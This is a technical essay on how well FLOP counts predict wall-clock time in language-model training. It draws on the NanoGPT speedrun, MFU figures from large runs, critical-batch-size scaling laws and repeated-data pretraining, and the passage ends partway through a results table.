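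Communication can slow training considerably even when each device's workload stays the same. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on up to 2,048 GPUs. Each GPU processed two sequences per iteration regardless of how many GPUs were used, so it did the same arithmetic each time. But its throughput fell by 37% when the number of GPUs rose from 128 to 2,048, so the same FLOPs took about 1.6 times as long. Power draw fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts per GPU, so the GPUs also used a lot of electricity while waiting.

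The main reason was that the GPUs split the parameters among themselves to save memory, so they had to collect each layer's parameters from one another just before using them. The delay from collecting them grew with the number of GPUs until it outlasted the arithmetic running at the same time. The loss of efficiency varies a lot between clusters, though. Willison (2022) quotes a test in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained 14.4 times faster on 16 servers than on one, which is 90% of the ideal speedup. The total batch size was the same in both cases, so each GPU had far fewer tokens to process with 16 servers.

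### Pipelines and experts

A model too large for one device can be split by layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. The first device runs the first few layers and passes the results to the second, and so on. To keep all the devices busy, the program divides each batch into microbatches, so the first device can start on the second microbatch while the second device works on the first. But the last device is idle until the first microbatch reaches it, and the early devices finish before the late ones.

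For p devices and m microbatches, Narayanan gives the idle time, as a fraction of the time the work would ideally take, as

idle time ÷ ideal time = (p − 1) / m

With eight devices and eight microbatches, the idle time is 7/8 of the ideal iteration time, so each iteration takes almost twice as long as it ideally would. With 32 microbatches it takes 22% longer than the ideal, and with 128 it takes 5% longer. The FLOP count is the same in all three cases. Dividing the batch into more microbatches reduces the idle time, but each microbatch needs enough tokens to make its matrix multiplications efficient, so pipelines also work best with large batches.

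Mixture-of-experts models require a different kind of communication because developers usually spread the parallel subnetworks, or experts, over several devices. Each token's activations have to travel to the devices that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back.

Suppose a layer has a width of 4,096, and each token uses four experts out of 128, spread evenly over eight H100s. A token's activations take up 8 kilobytes in 16-bit numbers. Sending them to four experts and returning four results would make 64 kilobytes, but on average one expert in eight is on the token's own device, so about 57 kilobytes have to cross the network. If each expert consists of two 4096×2048 matrices, the forward pass through four of them takes 134 million FLOPs. Per token, this means:

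| | Time per token |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic at the peak rate | 0.14 microseconds |
| Communication at 450 GB/s | 0.13 microseconds |
| Communication at 50 GB/s | 1.15 microseconds |

Communication takes about as long as the arithmetic on the fast network and more than eight times as long on the slow one. A larger batch doesn't solve this problem, as it does for gradients, because every additional token must also be sent. Wider experts would help because they do more arithmetic for each byte received.

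Developers therefore try to keep all the experts of a layer on devices with fast connections. Splitting a model by layers sends much less data over the network, because each token's activations cross the boundary between two devices only once, a transfer of 8 kilobytes in this example. *NVLink (plus Scale Up and Scale Out)* recommends placing whole layers on different racks for this reason. It also explains why Nvidia's newer systems, which connect 72 GPUs at high speed instead of eight, suit very large mixture-of-experts models.

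Routing also makes the matrix multiplications smaller. If each token goes to four of 128 experts, each expert receives one token in 32 on average. An H100 needs about 300 tokens per expert to stay busy, so the eight devices together have to process about 9,600 tokens at a time. That is easy with typical training batches but can be hard when a pipeline has already divided the batch into many small pieces.

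The tokens may also be unevenly distributed across devices. If the experts on one device receive twice as many tokens as the average, the other devices have to wait for it, and that part of the layer takes about twice as long as it would with an even distribution, although the total number of FLOPs is the same.

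## How closely FLOP counts track time in real training runs

A single operation can take far longer than its FLOP count suggests, but most of the time in a large training run usually goes to matrix multiplications that chips handle well. FLOPs could therefore still be a good guide to how long a whole run takes. To check, one can take two runs on the same hardware and split the speedup into two factors:

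speedup = reduction in FLOPs × increase in FLOPs performed per second

If the second factor stays close to 1, counting FLOPs gives nearly the same answer as measuring time.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the longest public series of such comparisons. On its main timed track, entrants use eight H100s to train a language model until its validation loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, falls to 3.28. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached that loss in llm.c, a training program Karpathy published in 2024. Entrants can change the architecture, the optimizer and the code, but the model may use only about 124 million parameters per token. To set a new record, a program must reach the loss faster than the previous best.

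METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had already fallen to three minutes by January 2025. It stayed near there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months.

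Some of the winning changes reduce FLOPs. Muon, which originated in the speedrun, reaches the target with fewer tokens, and shorter attention windows reduce the arithmetic per token because each token attends to fewer earlier ones. Other changes do the same arithmetic faster, such as moving the output layer to 8-bit numbers and writing kernels that access memory more efficiently.

In 2026 the researcher Hans Gundlach estimated how much each kind of change had contributed to the speedup. He had the AI systems Claude and Codex estimate the training tokens and FLOPs of the record-setting runs, then compared the FLOPs with the recorded times. The two fell almost in proportion. Over the whole period, FLOPs per run fell by a factor of about 28, and all other changes together made the runs only about 1.1 times faster.

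This is good evidence for FLOPs as a proxy, but the contest's starting point favoured that result. Gundlach points out that the first program was already well optimised, with fused operations and FlashAttention. The model it trained was a 2019 design. Contributors therefore had much more room to cut FLOPs than to raise utilisation. METR found that techniques imported from elsewhere produced a 6.7× speedup, compared with 3.0× from adaptations of existing ideas and 1.6× from new inventions.

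The factor of 1.1 is also a net figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) mentions that a new version of PyTorch, the software library that the program uses, made training 9% faster in 2024. That upgrade alone nearly accounts for the factor, and the 8-bit output layer and the better kernels added further gains. Either other changes lowered utilisation and cancelled some of these gains, or the FLOP estimates are somewhat off. One reason to suspect the estimates is that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting named window_size. Human contributors missed this for months, and an AI agent called Station discovered it. If the setting controlled the attention window, as its name suggests, anyone who estimated FLOPs from the source code would have got the wrong count for those months.

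A more serious limitation is that the records include only changes that saved time, so they can't show how often a cut in FLOPs fails to save time. They do show that contributors, who could speed up training however they liked, got most of their speedup by doing less arithmetic.

On the medium track, where the model has about 350 million parameters, Gundlach found a larger gap between FLOPs and time, though he still considers FLOPs a good proxy. He expects fixed costs such as data loading to matter more as record times shrink, so he recommends measuring FLOPs and data efficiency in future.

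### A diffusion language model

Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, made a cleaner comparison by changing one setting and leaving everything else alone. They used reinforcement learning to train language models that generate text by filling in masked words. The model generates each answer in 256 passes, and the program then uses the answer in eight updates. Each update needs an estimate of how likely the model was to produce that answer. Averaging over more random samples makes the estimate less noisy but takes more computation. For a model with N parameters, sequences of D tokens and M samples,

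FLOPs per answer = 2ND × (256 + 48M)

The 256 is for generation and the 48M is for the updates. The group ran 100 training steps on H200 GPUs with one, two and four samples:

| Samples | FLOPs per answer | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 608ND (100%) | 5.61 (100%) |
| 2 | 704ND (116%) | 6.78 (121%) |
| 4 | 896ND (147%) | 9.06 (161%) |

FLOPs predicted the total time to within about 10%, but were less accurate at predicting the extra time that more samples required. Going from one sample to four added 47% to the FLOPs but 61% to the time.

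The likely reason is that a FLOP takes longer in an update than in generation. Each additional sample took about 1.15 hours and added 96ND to the FLOPs per answer. Generation needed 512ND and, if the first sample also took 1.15 hours, lasted the other 4.5 hours. On that assumption, a FLOP in an update took almost 1.4 times as long as one in generation. Ou and colleagues suggest GPU utilisation, memory bandwidth and communication as possible causes but didn't measure them separately. Using more samples increases the share of FLOPs that come from updates, so the total FLOP count increasingly understates the time.

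### Utilisation in large runs

Laboratories use different hardware, so comparing them requires MFU. In a reply to Byrnes's essay, a reader listed published MFU figures from 2019 to 2025 and noted that they vary by less than a factor of two. The table adds Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from November 2026.

| Model or system | Year | Hardware | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
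| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | About 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | About 32,000 H100 | 39% |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% |

With Beam included, the highest utilisation figure is 2.6 times the lowest. Someone who planned Beam's run using Llama's utilisation would have expected it to take about half the time it did. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes Llama's utilisation to careful tuning of the hardware, the software and the way the work was divided among GPUs.

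Such figures are also defined in different ways. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a tool for modelling AI hardware and software, gives two for PaLM. The chips ran at 57.8% of their peak counting all the operations they performed, but at 46.2% counting only those the training required, which is the MFU. The chips therefore performed about a quarter more operations than the training required. The tool predicted an MFU of about 43% for PaLM, which is close, but it took an assumed efficiency of 47% as an input. A forecast like this still depends on someone knowing roughly how efficient such systems are.

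Beam's utilisation also depends on which period one measures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady running and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. Even the lower figure leaves out the time when training had stopped altogether. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.3×10^24 FLOPs. At 21% of the GPUs' combined peak, that would take

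3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (6,144 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.21) ≈ 1.15 million seconds

or 13.3 days. The run actually took 21.9 days, which corresponds to a utilisation of about 13%. For 1.7 of those days the cluster was doing other work. The run also recovered from interruptions 103 times, and a typical restart cost roughly an hour, mostly because the GPUs took a long time to get back to full speed. Near the end, the developers relaunched the run with a set of fixes. The share of time spent on updates that survived into the final model rose from 73% to 92%, with no change in the FLOPs per token.

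Beam's MFU was even lower in the next stage of training, which taught the model to handle long texts. It was 13.7% with contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with contexts of 512,000. These figures overstate the slowdown because the developers didn't count attention's FLOPs. Attention made up only about 2% of the total in the first stage, but its share would be larger with such long contexts.

Utilisation can also differ between models from the same developer. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Wani and colleagues list 7.5×10^23 FLOPs and 1.46 million H100-hours. For one with 70 billion, they list 6.6×10^24 FLOPs and 7 million H100-hours. The larger model took 8.7 times the FLOPs but only 4.8 times the H100-hours. If the figures cover the same work, GPUs were used almost twice as efficiently in training the larger model. But the FLOP figures match what the 6ND rule gives for the main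 training run alone, while the hours may include other work, such as fine-tuning.

### Five model sizes on the same four GPUs

Rotaru (2026), in *Neurograf v1*, provides a better test of how model size affects utilisation. He trained five Romanian language models on the same 131 billion tokens, with the same code and the same four H100s. Multiplying the reported MFU by the GPUs' peak rate and dividing by the tokens processed per second gives the FLOPs per token:

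| Parameters | MFU | Billion FLOPs per token | Seconds per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 12.4% | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 560 million | 48.1% | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 51.0% | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 3.2 billion | 51.9% | 19.6 | 9.5 |
| 6 billion | 41.8% | 36.6 | 22.1 |

FLOPs track training time very closely for the three middle models. The 3.2-billion-parameter model needs 6.1 times the FLOPs of the 560-million-parameter one and takes 5.6 times as long. FLOPs are almost useless for predicting time at the small end, where the 560-million-parameter model needs 4.4 times the FLOPs of the smallest model but takes only 13% longer per token.

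Rotaru attributes the smallest model's low utilisation to fixed overheads such as kernel launches, which take up most of the time when an iteration contains so little arithmetic.

Utilisation falls again for the largest model, which needs 1.9 times the FLOPs of the second largest but takes 2.3 times as long. Rotaru suspects that memory and communication are the cause, but he did not profile the individual kernels. In this run each GPU processed 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens before every update, only one at a time, which suggests that memory was tight.

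Timing small runs could mislead a researcher who tests ideas on a model with 160 million parameters and plans to use them at 3 billion. A change that adds 20% to the FLOPs might add almost nothing to the time at the small size, but nearly the full 20% at the large one. FLOPs measured on the small model may then predict time on the large model better than the small model's time does.

### How much faster software became after 2019

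The speedrun started with software from 2024, so it can't show how much earlier engineering contributed. To get a rough idea, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model in 2019 with Karpathy's reproduction of it in 2024. He put the original at up to $50,000 and the reproduction at $672. By his estimate, a dollar bought about 11 times as many FLOPs at peak speed in 2024, and the reproduction needed about a third of the FLOPs. That leaves

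$50,000 ÷ 11 ÷ 3 ÷ $672 ≈ 2.25

Gundlach attributes this remaining factor to better utilisation and other changes that don't reduce FLOPs. He warns that the prices and the amount of training data could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so the true figure might be negligible or quite large.

His calculation makes the factor too small because it mistakenly uses the H100's peak rate for sparse matrices. With the ordinary rate, which is half as high, a dollar bought only about 5.5 times as many FLOPs as in 2019, and the remaining factor doubles to 4.5.

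The cost of the original run is just as uncertain. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says OpenAI used 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. But $8 was the hourly price of a Cloud TPU device with four chips. If the 32 chips were in eight such devices, the run cost a quarter as much and the remaining factor falls to about 1.1. The comparison is therefore consistent with either a large improvement in software or almost none.

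Parker Whitfill, whose estimate METR cites, puts the total speedup since the original GPT-2 at 707× on fixed hardware, including the gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, whereas Gundlach finds a total cost reduction of about 75×. They nearly agree on the FLOPs needed, which they think fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27× to 41× over seven years. Dividing the totals by this range leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for everything else in Whitfill's estimate, but only about 2 to 3 in Gundlach's.

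Much of the disagreement probably comes from the two baselines. Whitfill compares the speed of today's program and the old one on the same machine, and a program written for older chips would leave much of a modern GPU idle. Gundlach compares each program on the hardware of its time, where the old one was at less of a disadvantage. For someone deciding whether to run old code on a new GPU, Whitfill's comparison is the relevant one, and FLOPs would be a poor proxy for time. But even in his estimate, the reduction in FLOPs contributes more to the speedup than everything else.

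### The work behind a stable utilisation

Byrnes argues that stable utilisation makes engineering look less important than it is. Utilisation tends to fall as chips get faster and clusters get larger, so engineers have to keep improving the software to hold it steady. In one of his examples, a company trains at 60% utilisation, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the connections between them are too slow. Its engineers then get utilisation back to 60%. An outsider who compares the two runs sees the same utilisation and a larger cluster, and concludes that software made no difference. Without the engineers' work, the second run would have taken 1.5 times as long.

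Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, but Beam's developers describe this kind of work. They found that one kernel occupied so much of each GPU that communication had to wait. Replacing it cut the time per iteration by 10% without changing the FLOPs the model required. Small gains can also take a lot of work. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors to the speedrun, and their answers imply that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labour, though METR considers this estimate highly uncertain.

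If Byrnes is right, the FLOPs of a finished run predict its time fairly well because engineers have already removed most of the delays. They haven't yet done this for a new method. Its FLOP count is a guide to how fast it might become, but its first timing may be much worse.

Better engineering can also speed up a run only until it reaches full utilisation, a limit that doesn't apply to reducing FLOPs. A run at 40% utilisation can become at most 2.5 times faster without using fewer FLOPs, lower precision or more chips. Byrnes thinks tuning the software for a fixed machine could yield a factor of 20 if the first version was careless, and perhaps a factor of 3 some months later. He doesn't believe such gains can keep multiplying year after year. Over long periods, then, changes in FLOPs should explain most of the improvement on a given machine, even if software tuning matters more over a few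 months.

### When FLOPs are good enough

FLOP counts tracked time best when the runs had a lot in common. Rotaru's three middle models share an architecture and a program, and each keeps the GPUs busy. For these models, FLOPs predicted relative time to within about 8%. The record-setting speedrun programs differ more from one another, but contributors had tuned all of them for speed on the same kind of machine.

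If a method needs 10% fewer FLOPs than its rival, a small difference in utilisation can cancel the gain, so the comparison needs measured times for both. A tenfold saving will almost certainly make the method faster, since utilisation differs by a factor of only 2.6 across the large runs in the table. The main exceptions are very small models and methods poorly suited to existing chips, such as removing individual weights at random.

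Better measurements could settle much of the rest. For the speedrun, someone could run the 2024 and 2026 versions of the model and training recipe, each with the software of both years, as far as the code allows. Running all four combinations on the same eight H100s would separate the effect of the software from that of the recipe, and a profiler would replace the estimated FLOPs with a count of the operations performed. Each combination would need several runs, because training times are noisy. Running the original GPT-2 program on the same machine would similarly test Whitfill's estimate.

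None of these runs would correct for the missing failures. To do that, researchers would have to collect FLOP-reducing methods before anyone knows whether they save time, put similar engineering effort into each, and report how many are faster.

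## Batch size and the exchange of devices for time

Iterations, FLOPs and time can rank two training runs differently even when both runs use the same model, optimizer and type of chip. With larger batches, a developer can use more devices at once and reach a target in fewer updates, but the run usually has to process more tokens, so it needs more FLOPs.

### Why doubling the batch helps less and less

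The gradient from one batch estimates the gradient over all the training data. Individual examples have different gradients, so averaging over more of them makes the estimate more reliable. Doubling the batch size halves the estimate's variance.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this speeds up training. An optimizer with a noisy gradient has to take small steps, because a large step in a bad direction can raise the loss. If every step has the best possible size, then

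improvement per iteration = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of the gradient between examples divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If it is 500,000 tokens, a batch of 50,000 achieves 9% of the largest possible improvement and a batch of 100,000 achieves 17%, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress. A batch of 5 million achieves 91%, and doubling it raises this only to 95%.

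### Iterations against tokens

By averaging this formula over a whole run, McCandlish's group derived a relation between S, the number of iterations a run needs to reach a target, and E, the number of tokens:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of iterations the run would need with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of tokens it would need with tiny ones. Since E equals S times the batch size, the relation amounts to two simpler formulas:

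iterations = S_min + E_min ÷ batch size

tokens = E_min + S_min × batch size

The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min, the minimum number of tokens divided by the minimum number of iterations. A run at that batch size needs twice the minimum of each.

Suppose S_min is 10,000 steps and E_min is 5 billion tokens, so the critical batch size is 500,000 tokens. The table applies the formulas to a model with 1 billion parameters on H100s at 40% utilisation. The last column assumes one GPU for every 62,500 tokens in the batch.

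| Tokens per batch | Iterations | Tokens | FLOPs | Hours on eight GPUs | Hours with GPUs in proportion to batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62,500 | 90,000 | 5.6 billion | 3.4×10^19 | 3.0 | 23.7 |
| 500,000 | 20,000 | 10 billion | 6.0×10^19 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 million | 12,500 | 25 billion | 1.5×10^20 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| 8 million | 10,625 | 85 billion | 5.1×10^20 | 44.7 | 2.8 |

Going from 500,000 to 2 million tokens per batch cuts the iterations by 37.5% but multiplies the FLOPs by 2.5. The largest batch is therefore best by iterations and the smallest is best by FLOPs. The batch size that gives the shortest wall-clock time depends on the number of devices. The smallest batch is fastest on eight GPUs, although exchanging gradients 90,000 times would add somewhat to the three hours. The largest is fastest if the number of GPUs can grow with the batch.

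Adding GPUs soon yields little extra speed. With batches of 8 million tokens, the run uses 128 GPUs instead of 32 but finishes only 15% sooner, so it takes 3.4 times as many device-hours. Larger batches can never bring the run below 10,000 iterations, so any speedup beyond that has to come from shorter iterations.

The critical batch size is a compromise between the two extremes. It minimizes the product of iterations and tokens, so it suits a developer who would accept 1% more compute for 1% fewer iterations. Larger batches suit a developer in a hurry, and smaller ones suit a developer short of money.

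### How the relation has held up

McCandlish and colleagues tested the relation on image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. Most runs fitted it well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for one small model to about 15,000 for an ImageNet classifier, and was larger for some games. The noise scale, which researchers can measure during a single run, predicted the critical batch size to within roughly a factor of ten.

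Language models are harder to test because the learning-rate schedule depends on the length of the run, and nobody knows in advance how long a run will take to reach the target. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained with each batch size for several different lengths. They fitted a curve of loss against tokens for each batch size and used it to estimate how many tokens that batch size would need to reach the target. The relation again fitted well, except at very small batch sizes. The critical batch size did not depend on the size of the model and grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, so four times as much data would allow batches about twice as large.

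The exception for very small batches matters because the relation implies that the smallest possible batch always uses the fewest tokens. When Bergsma's group trained a model with 610 million parameters on a fixed number of tokens, batches of 252 sequences gave the lowest loss, 2.563. Batches of 63 gave 2.579 and batches of 1,008 gave 2.592. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* proposes a scaling law that does have a best batch size, which for D training tokens is

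0.667 × D^0.566

For 20 billion tokens this gives about 450,000 tokens per batch, close to the 500,000 in the earlier example. The exact batch size does not matter much, because the largest batch that wastes no more than 5% of the compute is about four times the smallest.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, report a more serious failure of the relation. They studied a popular schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. During the constant phase, small batches needed fewer tokens than large ones to reach an easy target, as the relation predicts, but more to reach a hard one. Their revised formula includes a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches the target.

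The experimental design may partly explain this. Zhou's group used the same learning rate for every batch size, whereas the 2018 derivation assumes the best rate for each. Small batches usually need a lower learning rate, and without it the noise can stop the loss from falling further. The experiment shows that the relation can fail when the learning rate is fixed, but not that it would fail with proper tuning.

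The noise scale has less empirical support than the relation itself. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training from checkpoints of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using several batch sizes for each checkpoint. They looked for the largest batch size that, after 2 billion more tokens, gave a loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. This batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller. Its derivation assumes a simpler optimizer than Adam and a loss that curves equally in all directions, and neither assumption holds for these models.

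Papers also define the critical batch size differently, so their figures are often not comparable. McCandlish's definition allows twice the minimum number of tokens, and Merrill's differs from it. Another group, whose work Bergsma and colleagues discuss, allows only 20% more than the minimum, which would make the critical batch size in the example above 100,000 tokens instead of 500,000.

Because the useful batch size grows during training, a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill's group did this with the smaller OLMo model and reached a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer iterations. The method is meant to save iterations without using more tokens, so it should add few or no FLOPs.

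### Devices and time as separate budgets

A budget in device-hours treats devices and time as interchangeable, but only a run with large batches can make good use of 1,000 GPUs. A comparison on a fixed number of devices also doesn't show how much faster a method could train with more devices.

Essential AI makes this objection in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025). Its researchers trained 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and raised the number of chips from 8 to 128 as the batches grew. For each optimizer, they plotted the time to reach a given loss against the compute resources used. Muon's curve was better than AdamW's, so developers who use Muon can choose shorter runs or fewer chips. Such a curve shows how each optimizer performs under different deadlines, but it takes many more training runs than a single measurement.

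There is also a limit to how much time extra devices can save. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, point out that each batch has to wait for the previous one, and each layer for the layer before it. They estimated that, for a three-month run, utilisation would begin to fall significantly above about 10^28 FLOPs, and that a run above about 10^31 FLOPs would be infeasible. These estimates are theoretical and assume the hardware and training methods of 2024. Larger batches, or wider models with fewer layers, could raise both limits.

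### When the data run out

The relation between iterations and tokens assumes a supply of fresh data. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) studies the case where a developer has plenty of compute but has to train on the same data many times. Large batches can then lead to a worse model no matter how long it trains.

Min trained models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on a pool of 1 billion tokens, using sequences of 4,096 tokens. For each batch size, she tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data. These are the best results for the largest model:

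| Sequences per batch | Passes | Iterations | FLOPs | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20 | 153,000 | 1.8×10^20 | 3.001 |
| 64 | 20 | 76,000 | 1.8×10^20 | 2.977 |
| 128 | 16 | 31,000 | 1.4×10^20 | 2.998 |
| 256 | 12 | 11,000 | 1.1×10^20 | 3.037 |
| 512 | 8 | 3,800 | 7.2×10^19 | 3.124 |

The best batch had 64 sequences, or about 262,000 tokens. Two formulas from earlier work on single-pass training give optimal batch sizes 2.9 and 4.7 times as large for the same FLOPs. Min repeated part of the experiment on three separately sampled pools, and 64 was the best size each time.

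Training for longer doesn't make up for using the largest batches. After 12 passes with batches of 512, the validation loss had risen to 3.198, although the training loss was still falling. The model was overfitting, learning details of its training data that don't help with new text. Min thinks the noise from small batches helps prevent overfitting, much as weight decay does. Models trained with very small batches overfit too, probably because they get so many updates.

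Better handling of the data reduces the disadvantage of large batches. When Min packed documents into new sequences for every pass and changed how the model stores and regularizes its embeddings, the loss fell from 3.124 to 3.030 with batches of 512 and from 2.977 to 2.946 with batches of 64. The gap between the two batch sizes shrank by more than 40%.

Small batches need many iterations, so Min treats devices and time as separate constraints. This gives four cases:

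| | Unlimited time | Limited time |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited devices | Use the settings with the lowest loss | Use larger batches, or spend devices on shortening each iteration |
| Limited devices | Use the same settings, but process each batch in pieces | Choose the batch size, the number of passes and the division of work together |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with larger batches on 64 GPUs when the deadline was 8,000 iterations. When the deadline was 32,000 iterations, a smaller batch on 16 GPUs did better than larger batches on more GPUs.

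The earlier results show how this can happen. In 8,000 iterations, a run with batches of 64 completes only two passes and reaches a loss of 3.230, so batches of 512 are clearly better. In 32,000 iterations, a run with batches of 128 can complete its 16 passes and reach 2.998. Batches of 512 would need four times as many GPUs and never get below 3.124 with the same recipe.

Min measured these deadlines in iterations and assumed that each GPU always processes the same number of sequences at a time. She did not count the extra communication that more GPUs require, which would strengthen the case for using fewer.

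### Twenty-two years on 6,144 GPUs

Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique data to show how severe the time constraint could become. The recommended setting from her fitted formulas is 214 passes with batches of 1,536 sequences, or 340 million iterations. At an estimated 2.1 seconds per iteration on 6,144 H100s, training would take 22.6 years.

This run needs 9×10^26 FLOPs by the 6ND rule, less than a tenth of the level at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected utilisation to fall. If FLOPs were the only constraint, about 560,000 GPUs working at the same speed could finish in three months. But each of the 340 million iterations would then have to finish in 0.023 seconds. This problem is obvious when the budget is counted in iterations but can't be seen when it is counted in FLOPs.

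A developer can shorten each iteration by dividing the layers among more GPUs. In Min's simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model, eight times as many GPUs made iterations 3.75 times faster, and dividing the model further didn't help. The extrapolated run would still take about six years and use more than twice the device-hours.

The figure of 22.6 years is very uncertain, and Min calls it illustrative. The extrapolated model is 47 times larger than any in the experiments, and its data pool is over 3,000 times larger. Min also defined the stopping point strictly, as the first pass that brings the loss within 0.001 of its minimum. In her improved runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, stopping after 24 passes instead of 32 raised the loss by only 0.004, so a developer could probably save years by accepting a slightly worse model. The experiments give stronger evidence than the extrapolation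 that small batches can work better under a deadline, though so far only for small models trained with AdamW.

### Counting sequential and total FLOPs

FLOPs can represent both budgets if researchers count them in two ways. Laskin, Metz and colleagues (2020), in *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates*, used total FLOPs as a measure of cost and sequential FLOPs as a measure of time. Sequential FLOPs are the operations that have to happen one after another, on the assumption that a machine could process all the examples in a batch at once. For ordinary training,

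sequential FLOPs = total FLOPs ÷ batch size

For the model with 1 billion parameters, counting each token as one training example gives 1.2×10^14 sequential FLOPs for batches of 500,000 tokens and 7.5×10^13 for batches of 2 million. The reduction is 37.5%, the same as for iterations. Unlike an iteration count, sequential FLOPs also rise with model size.

Laskin's group wanted to test methods that make training less sequential. Normally, the first layer can't update until the backward pass has gone through all the others. Local methods give each layer, or group of layers, its own loss, so it can update without waiting for later ones. When each layer updates separately, the researchers divide the total FLOPs by both the batch size and the number of layers.

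By this measure, local methods trained a simple eight-layer network up to ten times faster and a small Transformer about twice as fast. But ordinary training usually reached the best final quality, and was more efficient for the highest accuracy target on ImageNet. The group also measured real speeds on four or eight chips, where local methods processed 8% to 41% more images per second than ordinary training split into a pipeline. Those measurements do not test the tenfold speedup, because they used different models and did not include time to a target.

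Sequential FLOPs are a poor predictor of wall-clock time because no real machine is that parallel, as Laskin and colleagues acknowledge. With batches of 500,000 tokens, 500,000 H100s could each process one token per iteration and, at their peak rate, finish the whole run in 0.12 seconds. But reading the parameters from memory once per iteration would take about 12 seconds over the run, and exchanging gradients would take even longer.

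The definition of sequential work can also change which model looks best. Bergsma and colleagues first estimated time as total FLOPs divided by batch size, as Laskin's group did for ordinary training. By this estimate, small models trained on a lot of data did well when time was short, because more data allows larger batches. In actual runs with large batches, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter on both FLOPs and estimated time.

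Bergsma's group then assumed that a machine could also do all the arithmetic for each token at once, so that time depends only on the number of iterations. Under this assumption, large models trained on little data looked fastest, because their extra arithmetic took no extra time. Real machines fall in between, because they can divide the work within a layer but still have to run the layers in order. A developer has to measure each model's time per iteration on a particular cluster to find out which would finish first there.

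## Whether the choice of unit changes which method wins

A method that wins by iterations can lose by time. It is hard to tell from most papers how often this happens, because comparisons that change the unit often also change the learning-rate schedule, the target or the length of the run. The AlgoPerf contests, experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, and agent contests run by Chen and colleagues provide enough data to separate some of these effects. The unit mattered a great deal on some individual tasks, but the target and the length of the run had more effect on which method won overall.

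### Six methods with the same number of hours

Kaddour and colleagues tested six methods that earlier papers had presented as faster ways to train language models. Two of them, layer stacking and layer dropping, reduce the compute per iteration. With layer stacking, a 24-hour run might use 4 layers for the first 3 hours, 8 layers until hour 7.2 and 16 layers after that. Layer dropping skips randomly chosen layers, more often as training goes on.

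Two other methods choose the training data. Selective backprop favours examples with a high loss. RHO loss favours examples that are hard for the model but easier for a second model trained on separate data, because an example that is hard for both may be noise. The last two methods are optimizers. Lion uses only the signs of averaged gradients, and Sophia periodically estimates the curvature of the loss.

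The group trained two language models, BERT and T5, for 6, 12 and 24 hours. They converted all times to hours on a reference machine, one for BERT and another for T5, and set the learning rate to finish decaying exactly when the budget ran out. They then fine-tuned the models on test tasks. The table gives scores averaged over three runs, for BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and for T5 on a test of following instructions.

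| Method | BERT, 6 h | 12 h | 24 h | T5, 6 h | 12 h | 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | – | – | – |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | – | – | – |
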